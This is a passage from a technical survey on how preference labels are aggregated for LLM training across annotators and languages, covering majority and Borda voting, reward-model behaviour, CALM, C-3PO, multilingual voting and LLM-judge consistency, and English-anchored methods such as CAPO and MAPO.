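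The bottom row is the best evidence that the two groups judge differently, since no tie rule affects it. Jha treats the row's 9.2% as a minimum because items without a split are probably easier. An earlier, much smaller test in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with hired outsiders on 209 items. These two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

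Even so, expert labels and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order under every rule but one. Each model's position rests on thousands of comparisons, and conflicts in opposite directions largely cancel out. The models were also fairly far apart, and switching from experts to crowdworkers moved each model's win rate by about two percentage points. However, two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would move in a ranking of ten, assuming the models are evenly spaced and shift independently.

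A stable ranking gives little assurance that the labels are good for training, because training uses each label separately and a wrong winner on one prompt doesn't cancel a wrong winner on another. Jha expects reward models to be affected but did not train one, and he compared kinds of annotators, not languages. But two annotators can disagree in any language, and small languages are more likely to have only two per item. In the six-language privacy dataset that Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji audited, the undocumented habit of keeping Annotator A's version served as a tie rule.

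### Where people draw the line at hate speech

With three annotators and two labels, a majority vote never ties, but it discards the vote of any annotator who is outvoted. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines which votes are lost this way in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

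Among the test posts on which annotators disagreed, 42.6% were split only between "hateful" and "offensive", moderately more than the 33% that an even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would give. Disagreement was most common when the majority label was "offensive", occurring on 67.9% of those posts, compared with 35.5% of posts with the majority label "normal".

The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who chose different labels for these hateful-or-offensive posts, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the conflicts. The annotators probably noticed the same slur or threat but judged it differently. With three people per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether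 those differences in judgment came from culture or personal temperament.

They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the majority labels, which didn't show whether a vote was two to one or unanimous. BERT correctly classified 80.1% of the test posts with unanimous votes and 57.9% of the others. Its confidence still averaged 0.71 on the hateful-or-offensive posts it got wrong.

The team also tried two ways to preserve the minority votes: training on the proportions of votes and giving each annotator a separate output in the model. Neither improved accuracy on the disputed posts (57.7% and 54.5%), and the team concludes that developers have to address the problem earlier, when they design the annotation task. The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly, because accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a model that had also learned the minority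 view would not score higher for it. The model's confidence on the posts it got wrong did fall, to 0.65 and 0.50, which is arguably better behaviour when three annotators disagreed.

### What a reward model learns from mixed votes

A developer can skip the vote on each item and give the reward model every individual judgment. The training then does the combining. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what rule this amounts to. They call anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It could be the annotator's country or the instruction they read. They proved that with unlimited data, every pair of answers equally common, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. For $m$ answers, this is the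 average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The Borda count and the majority vote always agree when there are two answers, but can disagree when there are three. In the earlier pool of English, Hindi and Swahili speakers, for example, the 54.5% who prefer A to B might rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 45.5% might rank them B, C, A.

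| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| B | 45.5% | – | 100% | 72.8% |
| C | 45.5% | 0% | – | 22.8% |

If the whole pool votes on each pair, A beats both B and C, and a reward model trained on those majority labels ranks A first. If the developer instead enters every judgment as its own record, the model ranks B first, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same.

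Some would prefer B anyway, because nobody ranks it last. But B's victory depends on how often C is sampled, which is harder to defend. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO also ranks answers by a Borda count, weighting each comparison by how often the rival answer appears in the data. If A and B appear equally often in this example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than about 9% of the sampled answers. A developer could cross that threshold by adding another model to generate answers, without any annotator changing their mind about A or B. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

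Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that omit it. This saves most users a few lines of reading, but poorer students may miss information they need to pay for college. The team proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many there are. Shirali and colleagues reached a similar result for any dataset that doesn't record who made each judgment. Asking annotators to compare three answers instead of two may help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue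 for this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026).

The Borda count does rank answers by average benefit if people differ only through random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The jury theorem supports voting under similar conditions, when annotators make independent mistakes about the same thing. The Borda ranking becomes unreliable when one group consistently values something that another doesn't.

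Experiments with real models fit this picture fairly well. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained only on harmlessness ratings preferred the unsafe answer for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness ratings for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. That last rate reflects a standard that neither set of raters had applied. Two language teams working from different definitions of harm could produce a similar mixture without anyone noticing.

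*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked two small models during DPO training on data with conflicting opinions. As training went on, the models increasingly favoured the chosen answer in pairs that reflected the majority's view and the rejected answer in pairs that reflected the minority's. This is unavoidable where two records contain the same pair with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, because any gain on one is a loss on the other.

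Zhang and colleagues found that training reward models on every annotator's vote did not make them less decisive about disputed pairs. The models still gave these pairs about as large a score difference as pairs on which annotators agreed. One possible reason is that a model can't easily predict from the text of two answers that people will disagree about them, so it scores the pair like similar ones that caused no dispute.

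### When most people accept several answers

All of these rules assume that one answer should win. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957. In 1963, it joined with Singapore and with Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo, to form Malaysia. Either year can be a good answer, but a vote would keep only one.

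To find out how often a prompt has more than one acceptable answer, the team asked participants to mark each answer as acceptable or not, instead of choosing one. Twenty Malaysians from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous backgrounds read prompts in Malay or English about local topics such as religion, work and language. Each prompt came with three answers from language models, and three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support. For one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. A single-winner rule would have discarded the second answer.

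The 79% alone doesn't show that people with different cultural perspectives find different answers valid, although the team sees it as evidence of this. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Generous raters and bland answers could explain the result as well as cultural differences could. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, but the paper quotes only a few. Because people were assigned to prompts at random, a question about Sabah may also have had no raters from Sabah.

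Whatever people's reasons for accepting the answers, a developer who marks the top answer as chosen and the others as rejected teaches the model to avoid answers that most of the participants found acceptable. For 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for first, so a tie rule had to pick one. Chua and colleagues count 57 wins for the answers in position A and 36 for those in position B, although participants accepted B slightly more often than A (220 times against 212). They describe their tie-breaking only as arbitrary, but these counts suggest that ties went to whichever answer came first in the list.

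## Votes across languages by models and model judges

A developer who can't find enough annotators in a language can instead take a vote among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question in several languages, and the most common answer becomes a training target, a reply to the user or a judgment of another model's output. This costs little and needs no labels. But every vote comes from the same model, so agreement among eight languages is weaker evidence than agreement among eight people.

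### How CALM builds its training data

CALM, short for Cross-Lingual Self-Aligning ability of Language Models, uses such a vote to produce preference pairs. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind NVIDIA's dataset) proceed in four steps:

1. Translate each multiple-choice question so that it exists in English, Chinese and French, unless the dataset already has all three versions.
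2. Sample three answers in each language. Each answer gives an explanation and then an option.
3. Count all nine answers together and take the most frequent option as the target.
4. Pair answers that chose the target with answers that didn't, and translate the chosen answer into the language of the rejected one.

DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Suppose the English answers are B, B and C, the French ones B, C and C, and the Chinese ones A, A and B. B wins with four votes out of nine, a plurality but not a majority. For the Chinese question, one resulting pair has an English explanation for B, translated into Chinese, as the chosen answer and the model's own Chinese explanation for A as the rejected one. The French question also gets B as its target, although two of the three French answers were C.

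Four answers to this question chose B and five didn't, so it could produce 20 pairs. The team obtained 17,244 pairs from about 21,600 medical questions, so it must have kept only a fraction of the possible pairs.

The rule gives no language a special status. Wang and colleagues prefer it to an English standard because models sometimes produce facts in other languages that they fail to produce in English. English still has the most influence on the result. It supplied a third of the votes but 47% to 58% of the winning answers, depending on the model and dataset, while Chinese supplied 17% to 22%. Nearly 80% of the final training data was in Chinese or French, so the training mostly moved answers in those languages towards ones that were common in English.

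### What CALM improved

The team tested CALM on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on X-CSQA, a set of commonsense questions in six languages. It used two general models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Self-RAG, a system that looks up textbook passages before it answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over English and Chinese for MedQA and over all six languages for X-CSQA. For the middle column, the team trained the model to imitate the winning answers without showing it any rejected ones.

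| Model and test | Before training | Imitating winners | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 58.2% | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Self-RAG, MedQA | 59.9% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Mistral, MedQA | 43.1% | 44.1% | 45.7% |
| Llama, X-CSQA | 58.8% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Mistral, X-CSQA | 50.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% |

Answers also became more consistent. On X-CSQA, the team's score for identical answers across languages rose from 57.7 to 61.1 for Llama and from 50.5 to 57.3 for Mistral.

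CALM assumes that the most common answer is the one most likely to be right. Wang and colleagues found that the voted answers were more accurate than those in any single language, but they call the improvement modest. A later test of similar targets found only about half of them correct (see the section on costs to smaller languages).

One of the published pairs has a wrong target. The question describes a farmer who could raise a good chicken and asks what the farmer wasn't ready to move up to. The correct option is a cow, but a rooster won the vote and a hen was the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues argue that training on this pair can still help, because the explanation for the rooster includes the correct interpretation of "move up" as taking on a harder task.

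Llama scored 62.5% on the English medical questions when trained only on pairs whose chosen answer was correct, against 63.5% when trained on all the pairs. Wrong chosen answers therefore don't seem to do much harm here. But removing them also made the training set smaller, so the experiment can't show whether a set as large as the original, with only correct chosen answers, would have worked better.

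Some of the gain may have little to do with pooling knowledge. Mistral's accuracy on the English commonsense questions rose from 60.1% to 68.1% after CALM training on commonsense questions, and to 70.8% after CALM training on medical ones. Medical facts can't explain the larger rise, so the model may simply have become better at writing an explanation and then picking an option.

The effect on languages outside the vote is also unclear. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy also improved in Japanese, Italian and German, which they left out of training. Llama's accuracy in Japanese was 49.2% before training. One of their tables lists it as 53.6% after training, but another, apparently for the same setup, lists it as 44.0%, which would be a decline.

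Wang and colleagues intend CALM for culture-independent questions, those with the same correct answer everywhere. They apply this limit by choosing suitable datasets, and none of CALM's four steps checks whether a question is culture-independent. On the tipping question, CALM would train the model to give the winning answer in the outvoted languages too. A developer who wants to use CALM on real users' questions has to remove the culture-dependent ones first. Even medical exams may contain some, since guidelines differ between countries.

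### C-3PO: voting when no answer is correct

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* applies a vote to the culture-dependent questions that CALM leaves out. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen designed its method, C-3PO, for cases where the model has already been given the user's identity. Suppose a developer's instructions describe the user as British. If the model names Shakespeare when the user asks in English about literature, but Cervantes when the user asks in Spanish, it has followed the language of the question instead of the instructions.

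The questions come from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in different cultures that Myung and colleagues published in 2024. One question is about common snacks for preschool children in Assam, India. BLEnD links each option to a place: finger-shaped biscuits to North Korea, jam sandwiches to Algeria, semolina to Assam and toast to Greece. Resck and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to remove the place from each question and to translate the options. Without the place, no option is correct, but each answer shows which culture the model drew on.

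The study used eight languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. The training set has 1,394 multiple-choice items based on 275 questions, and the test set has 391 items based on 79 other questions. In a check of 240 translated items, 1.7% still contained the place name and 7.1% had minor translation errors in the answer options.

The model answers each training item once in each language. The option with the most votes becomes the target if at least two languages chose it and no other option ties with it. Suppose English, Spanish and Chinese give A, Arabic and Persian give B, Korean gives C, Indonesian gives D, and the Greek answer is unusable. A becomes the target with three of the eight languages. A strict majority rule would require five, so the item would have no target.

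C-3PO then creates one preference pair in every language, with A as the chosen answer. Where the model gave a different answer, that answer becomes the rejected one. In Greek and the languages where the model already chose A, the rejected answer is a random other option. CALM creates pairs only where answers differ, whereas C-3PO also trains the model to strengthen its existing answer in the languages where it chose A.

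Some languages disagree with the winner far more often than others, and without an adjustment they would receive most of the corrections. Resck and colleagues therefore drop some items at random. An item's chance of being kept depends on whichever of its dissenting languages dissents least often across the dataset. For example, if Greek dissents more often than English overall, an item on which only Greek dissents is more likely to be dropped than one on which both do.

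The procedure balanced corrections across languages well for two of the three models. Llama 3.1 8B received between 222 and 273 corrections per language and Gemma 2 27B between 162 and 206, but Qwen2.5 3B still received 502 in Greek and 278 in Spanish. These counts include languages whose answers were unusable. The procedure does not affect which answer wins, so three languages with similar training text can still outvote the others.

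### A kappa that counts unusable answers

Resck and colleagues measure consistency with a variant of Fleiss's kappa that treats languages as annotators. They needed a variant because models sometimes reply in the wrong format or invent an option. If a model gives usable answers in only two of eight languages, and both answers are A, discarding the other six would produce perfect agreement. Grouping all unusable answers into a single "invalid" category would also overstate agreement, because two unrelated failures would count as a match.

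The variant, Singleton Fleiss's kappa, puts each unusable answer in its own category, so that answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer. In the example, one of the 28 language pairs agrees, so raw agreement is 3.6% instead of 100%.

The extra categories hardly affect the agreement expected by chance. With $N$ items, $n$ languages, a share $\epsilon$ of unusable answers, and $p_v$ as the share of all answers that chose the valid option $v$, it is

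$$P_e = \sum_{v} p_v^2 + \frac{\epsilon}{Nn}$$

The test set has 391 items in eight languages, or 3,128 answers. If 5% of them were unusable, the last term would be about 0.000016. A developer can therefore compare models with different failure rates without deciding which items to exclude.

### What C-3PO changed

Kappa rose by 0.07 to 0.10 in all three models. The table shows the result before and after training, first without a stated user identity and then with a persona prompt. The persona prompt assigns the model one of eight nationalities and asks it to answer accordingly. Persona adherence is the share of answers that match the stated country. Cultural knowledge is accuracy on the original BLEnD questions, which name a place and so have a correct answer.

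| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, no persona | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.581 → 0.658 |
| Kappa, with persona (average) | 0.324 → 0.409 | 0.424 → 0.473 | 0.618 → 0.664 |
| Persona adherence | 42.4% → 43.2% | 49.9% → 43.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |
| Knowledge, eight training countries | 62.7% → 62.4% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% |
| Knowledge, other countries | 59.5% → 59.8% | 62.2% → 56.7% | 65.7% → 63.3% |

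Kappa also rose on questions without options, from 0.111 to 0.140 for Llama and from 0.237 to 0.283 for Gemma, although it was much lower than on questions with options.

As Llama became more consistent, its persona adherence fell by 6.8 points and its knowledge about the eight countries by 7.8 points. Resck and colleagues suspect that Llama lost this knowledge and adherence because its answers depended most strongly on the language of the question, so making them agree disturbed more of its knowledge about each culture. They recovered most of the loss with a softer vote, which adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each option in each language, gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident, and drops items on which the top two options are close. Where the model's top choice in a language matches the winner, the method uses its second choice in that language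 as the rejected answer. With this version, Llama's adherence was 48.2% and its knowledge of the eight countries 67.9%, and its consistency didn't change significantly. The team tested these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

The vote also favoured the United States. An even spread over BLEnD's 17 places would give each 5.9% of the answers chosen. Answers linked to the US made up 10.2% of Qwen's answers before training but 14.3% of the consensus answers, and this 4.1-point rise was the largest among the models. Nigeria's share fell from 3.2% to 1.9%. After training, however, the US share of Qwen's own answers was 11.3% and Nigeria's was 3.4%. No country's share moved by more than 1.2 points after training in any of the three models.

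The slant may have failed to carry over because the light training moved the models only part of the way towards the consensus. Longer training might therefore give a different result. Another possible reason is that the training and test items offer different options, since the consensus answers appear to come from the training items and the other shares from the test items.

### When one answer should hold in every language

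Resck and colleagues argue that when a user's identity is fixed, a model's answers should be consistent across languages. A user from Mexico who switches from Spanish to English is still from Mexico. They regard an answer that changes with the language as a failure to follow instructions, so they don't have to decide whose culture is correct. Their argument is persuasive for the case they describe.

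Resck and colleagues themselves point out that a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is consistent but wrong every time. The vote uses no persona, so its target is whatever answer most languages give, whoever the user is. Training on that target made the models more uniform but not noticeably better at answering as someone from the stated country. Adherence rose by 0.8 points in one model and fell in the other two.

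The largest gains in kappa for Llama and Gemma also came without a persona. Resck and colleagues write that adapting to the language of the question is often appropriate when there is no persona, and that their findings are not an argument for consistency in such cases. If someone asks in Greek what a common children's snack is and the model knows nothing else about them, the language is useful evidence about where they live. C-3PO trains on questions like this one, and this discourages the model from using that evidence.

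They also warn that someone could use consistency training to impose one culture's answers on everyone, simply by replacing the vote with a chosen target. They recommend it only where a stated identity determines the expected culture, and they advise developers to check before release how often the model's answers match each country's. Developers who follow this advice would probably do better to also include the identity in the training prompts.

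### Voting at answer time

A model can also vote without further training by answering a question in several languages and showing the user the most common answer. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 17 languages on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They compared four answers in randomly chosen languages with four answers to the same English question.

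| Model | At least one of four correct: English | At least one of four correct: random languages | Vote correct: English | Vote correct: random languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

Using several languages made it more likely that at least one of the four answers was correct, but less likely that a correct answer won the vote. With 17 answers, the advantage in having at least one correct answer grew to about eight points. Gao and colleagues see this as a large potential gain that voting fails to capture.

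The potential gain is probably smaller than it looks. GPQA questions have four options, so four random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time, and 17 would include it more than 99% of the time. More varied answers raise the chance of including the right answer even if the model is no better at answering the questions. To benefit from the variety, a developer needs some way to recognise the correct answer.

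When only a few languages lead to the correct answer, adding more languages to a vote adds more wrong votes. Gao and colleagues found that voting did worse as the number of languages grew, even with the best choice of languages. They also tested the four languages that most often included a correct answer, which they could identify only because they had the answer key. With human translations, a vote among these four beat the matching English vote for only one of the three models.

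Asking the model to pick the best answer usually worked less well than voting. In one test, Qwen compared answers in English, Spanish, Japanese and Thai. It selected the English answer 42.3% of the time when that answer was correct and 39.3% of the time when it was wrong. It selected the Thai answer 7.4% of the time when that answer was correct, so a wrong English answer was about five times as likely to be selected as a correct Thai one. A developer who replaces a vote with a model's choice may come close to making English the standard.

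Voting across languages does better on questions of fact. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models translate each factual question from a dataset called CLIKE into 13 languages, answer it in each, and translate the answers back. A vote over these answers was correct for 72.3% of the questions, compared with 61.2% for a vote over 13 answers in the question's own language and 54.6% for a single direct answer. The gain was larger for questions in Japanese, where the multilingual vote was correct for 72.1%, the Japanese vote for 53.3% and a direct answer for 39.3%.

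The question format may explain part of the contrast with GPQA. CLIKE asks for a name or a fact without offering options. A model that doesn't know where someone was born may name a different city in each language, so three languages that agree on the right city can win with three votes out of 13. GPQA offers four options, so wrong answers coincide much more often. The task also matters, because a fact that the model can't recall in Japanese may be easy to recall in English, whereas a difficult physics problem stays difficult in any language.

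Diskind and colleagues found room for improvement here too, since at least one of the 13 answers was correct for 86.3% of the questions. They caution that such ceilings can be too optimistic.

### Judges whose verdicts depend on the language

Developers also use language models as judges to decide which answers to reward and which models to release. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) identifies 33 papers that use such judges in multilingual or low-resource work and lists only one that combines several judges' verdicts into one. It also finds that researchers tend to trust the verdicts too much.

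Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether a model judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. Five models judged each reference answer in five parallel datasets, which together cover 25 languages. They report an average Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3 for agreement across languages, but the results in their main table average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

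These values need careful reading because every answer in the study was a reference answer, and most judges called most of them correct. This lowers kappa, as a set of mostly harmless texts does. The raw agreement in the table below is calculated from the published accuracy and kappa.

| Judge and dataset | Answers judged correct | Kappa | Raw agreement between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
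| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 is the highest in the study, but its verdicts on summaries differed between languages far more often than GPT-3.5's verdicts on question answering. GPT-3.5 wasn't necessarily the better judge, since a model that approves everything is also consistent. Checking whether GPT-3.5 did this would require wrong answers, which Fu and Liu left out because it is hard to obtain parallel ones across languages.

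Some of the comparisons are still informative. Judges agreed with their own English verdicts more often in European languages than in low-resource ones, and for mathematics in Telugu, kappa with English was as low as 0.002. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped a little, raising kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32 with general instructions.

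As a remedy, Fu and Liu propose an ensemble, in which three open models judge the answer and the majority decides. All three judge it in the same language, so the vote is across models, not languages. In ten comparisons, the ensemble was more consistent than its worst member eight times, but more consistent than its best member only twice. An ensemble therefore protects developers who don't know which judge to trust, but those who can test the judges first would usually get more consistent verdicts from the best one. The comparisons did not measure accuracy.

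### When a multilingual vote makes a judge worse

Fu and Lu (2026) later tested a vote across languages in *When Languages Disagree*. They gave a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B a question and one answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct, which it was half the time. In the multilingual vote, the judge assessed translations of the same item, and the majority verdict counted as its decision.

| Dataset | Single judge | Multilingual vote | SEMJ |
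|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (commonsense) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X-Mt | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| XStoryCloze (stories) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

On XCOPA and Wino-X, voting across languages reduced a somewhat useful judge to chance level. On the other four datasets, it helped by about a point. Voting over repeated verdicts in one language barely changed the results on any dataset, so the losses came from adding languages, not from voting itself. In one Wino-X example, the task is to decide whether "it" refers to a bag or a toy in a sentence about a bag that ripped. Translating the sentence into a language with grammatical gender can reveal the answer or change it, which may be one reason the losses on Wino-X were so large.

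Fu and Lu's method, SEMJ (Self-Evolving Multilingual Judge), has a judge reconsider an item when its verdicts differ between languages. The judge first gives a verdict and a reason in each of four languages. If fewer than 80% of the language pairs agree, it receives all the verdicts and reasons and judges the item again, up to three times. With four yes-or-no verdicts, a three-to-one split gives only 50% agreement, so the judge continues until all four verdicts agree or it runs out of attempts.

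SEMJ beat both the single judge and the vote on all six datasets. Part of the gain comes from reconsidering the verdict, because a judge that did so in one language also improved on most of the datasets. SEMJ still beat that judge by 0.5 to 4.2 points. It also helped stronger models, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6% on XCOPA. It requires up to a dozen verdicts per item, plus the translations.

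### Why languages are not independent voters

One model's answers in different languages don't meet the jury theorem's condition that voters make their mistakes independently. The model uses the same parameters for every language, so a false claim learned from English text can reappear in Korean and Greek. Translations of one English question also share its ambiguities. Resck and colleagues found another shared influence in the inner layers of their three models, a preference for American answers that appeared across several languages.

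A standard approximation from statistics shows how much this matters. If $n$ voters have mistakes with an average correlation of $\rho$, their vote share is about as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. When mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and all $n$ votes count. When every voter makes the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and the whole group is worth one vote.

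Fu and Liu's results allow a rough estimate. Every answer they used was a reference answer, so two verdicts that agree are either both right or both wrong, and kappa behaves much like a correlation between mistakes. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.37 for yes-or-no verdicts on question answering in 11 languages. By the formula, those verdicts carry about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and adding more languages at the same kappa would never raise this above 2.7.

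The approximation wrongly assumes that the model is equally accurate in every language. If it is right 60% of the time in English and 40% of the time in three other languages, those three can outvote a correct English answer even when the mistakes are fully independent. The model can also be right in another language when it is wrong in English. Diskind and colleagues tested facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages studied. On these, a selection method that could prefer a minority answer improved accuracy by 16.0 points over a direct answer, compared with 15.3 for a majority vote. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the correct answer to a local question appearing in only one or two languages.

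Before relying on a multilingual vote, a developer should use questions with known answers to compare it with a vote among the same number of answers in the model's best language. It also helps to count how often the model gives the same wrong answer in two languages. If this happens often, a unanimous vote shows little more than that the model is consistent.

Training on the results of a vote makes this problem worse. CALM and C-3PO aim to make answers more alike across languages, which also makes any remaining mistakes more alike. If the correlation between eight languages rose from 0.3 to 0.5, their votes would be equivalent to those of 1.8 independent voters instead of 2.6. A second round of voting would then look more decisive than the first, even though it rested on less evidence.

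## Using a dominant language as the standard

A developer can also skip the vote and treat the answer in one language, nearly always English, as correct. This rule never produces a tie, and it prevents unreliable answers in several languages from outvoting a reliable answer in one. But it gives speakers of other languages no influence over the result, and a developer can adopt it without noticing.

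### Four ways English enters the data

Suppose a user asks in Japanese for help with a formal thank-you letter. Japanese letters of this kind traditionally open with a remark about the season, whereas an English letter usually thanks the reader straight away.

English can shape the model's answer through the guidelines that annotators follow. If a developer writes in English that a good letter states its purpose in the first sentence, and then translates this rule, Japanese annotators will mark down the traditional opening even if they would use it themselves. This influence is hard to spot later because the data contain only Japanese text and Japanese annotators' judgments.

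Translated preference data make English the standard more openly. The developer translates an English prompt and two English letters into Japanese and keeps the label that marks one letter as better, without having a Japanese speaker judge them.

English answers can also serve as references. For example, the model writes several versions of a letter in Japanese and one in English, and the developer marks the Japanese version closest to the English one as the chosen answer. A remark about the season counts against a Japanese version because the English letter contains nothing like it.

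A reward model trained on English comparisons scores the Japanese letters directly, without needing an English letter, but it learned what makes a letter good from judgments about English ones.

Removing English from one of these stages leaves it in the others. A company that hires annotators in Tokyo but gives them guidelines translated from English is still applying an English standard.

### Training on translated comparisons

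Dang and colleagues, who machine-translated their prompts from English, also tested how much training on English comparisons alone helps other languages. They trained Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, on four mixtures of prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over all 23 languages. The remaining judgments were ties.

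| Training prompts | Wins | Losses | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 46.4% | 38.9% | 7.5 points |
| 50,000 across 5 languages | 54.4% | 35.8% | 18.6 points |
| 50,000 across 23 languages | 54.0% | 38.0% | 16.0 points |
| 230,000 across 23 languages | 53.4% | 37.0% | 16.4 points |

These results come from RLOO, a reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores new answers that the model writes throughout training. With DPO, the lead was only 2.7 points for English prompts alone and 9.9 points for the same number of prompts across 23 languages.

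English comparisons therefore help other languages, but replacing 40,000 of the English prompts with Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese ones more than doubled the lead. The lead also grew in languages outside the training data, from about 7 points after English-only training to 19 points after training in five languages.

This 2024 work can't show whether the training suited local customs, because culturally specific questions were deliberately left out of the test set. Dang and colleagues also warn that their prompts come disproportionately from Western countries and the Global North.

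*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) used translations that people had corrected by hand, to avoid the stilted wording of machine translation. The corrected version is the chosen answer, with the raw machine translation as the rejected one. In one example, the machine left the English word "turncoat" in a German sentence, and the editor replaced it with the German word for traitor.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 such pairs for each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese. They also changed the DPO loss, dropping the frozen copy of the model and adding a ratio:

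$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\big[\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_w \mid x)}{\log p(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The constant α sets the weight of the ratio. Pokharel and colleagues intend the ratio to grow as the model becomes more confident in the chosen answer, but it shrinks, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. For example, the ratio is 0.5 if the chosen answer has a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −20, but it rises to 2 if the numbers are swapped and the model favours the rejected answer. So it is unclear why this term should help.

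On a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the CAPO model averaged 7.40 over seven languages, compared with 7.03 for the untrained model. English rose from 7.83 to 8.08, slightly less than with DPO, and German fell from 7.43 to 7.07. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs averaged only 7.09, so the corrected translations can't explain much of the gain by themselves. The experiment didn't include a model trained on uncorrected translations, so it can't show how much the human editing helped. Editing also improves only the wording, since every source sentence was English and the editors' job was to express it well in another language.

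### How MAPO scores reasoning against English

MAPO, short for Multilingual-Alignment-as-Preference Optimization, uses English answers as references. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, designed it for mathematics, where models often solve a problem in English and fail on the same problem in Bengali or Thai. The method assumes that an answer in another language is better if its reasoning follows the English answer more closely. It works as follows:

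1. The model answers a problem once in English and several times in another language.
2. A separate translation model scores how well each of these other answers matches the English one.
3. The scores rank the answers, and training moves the model towards the higher-ranked ones.

The translation model doesn't translate anything here. It receives a Chinese answer $Y$ and calculates how probable the existing English answer $\bar{Y}$ would be as its translation. If the English answer consists of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

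$$s(Y) = P(\bar{Y} \mid Y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, Y)$$

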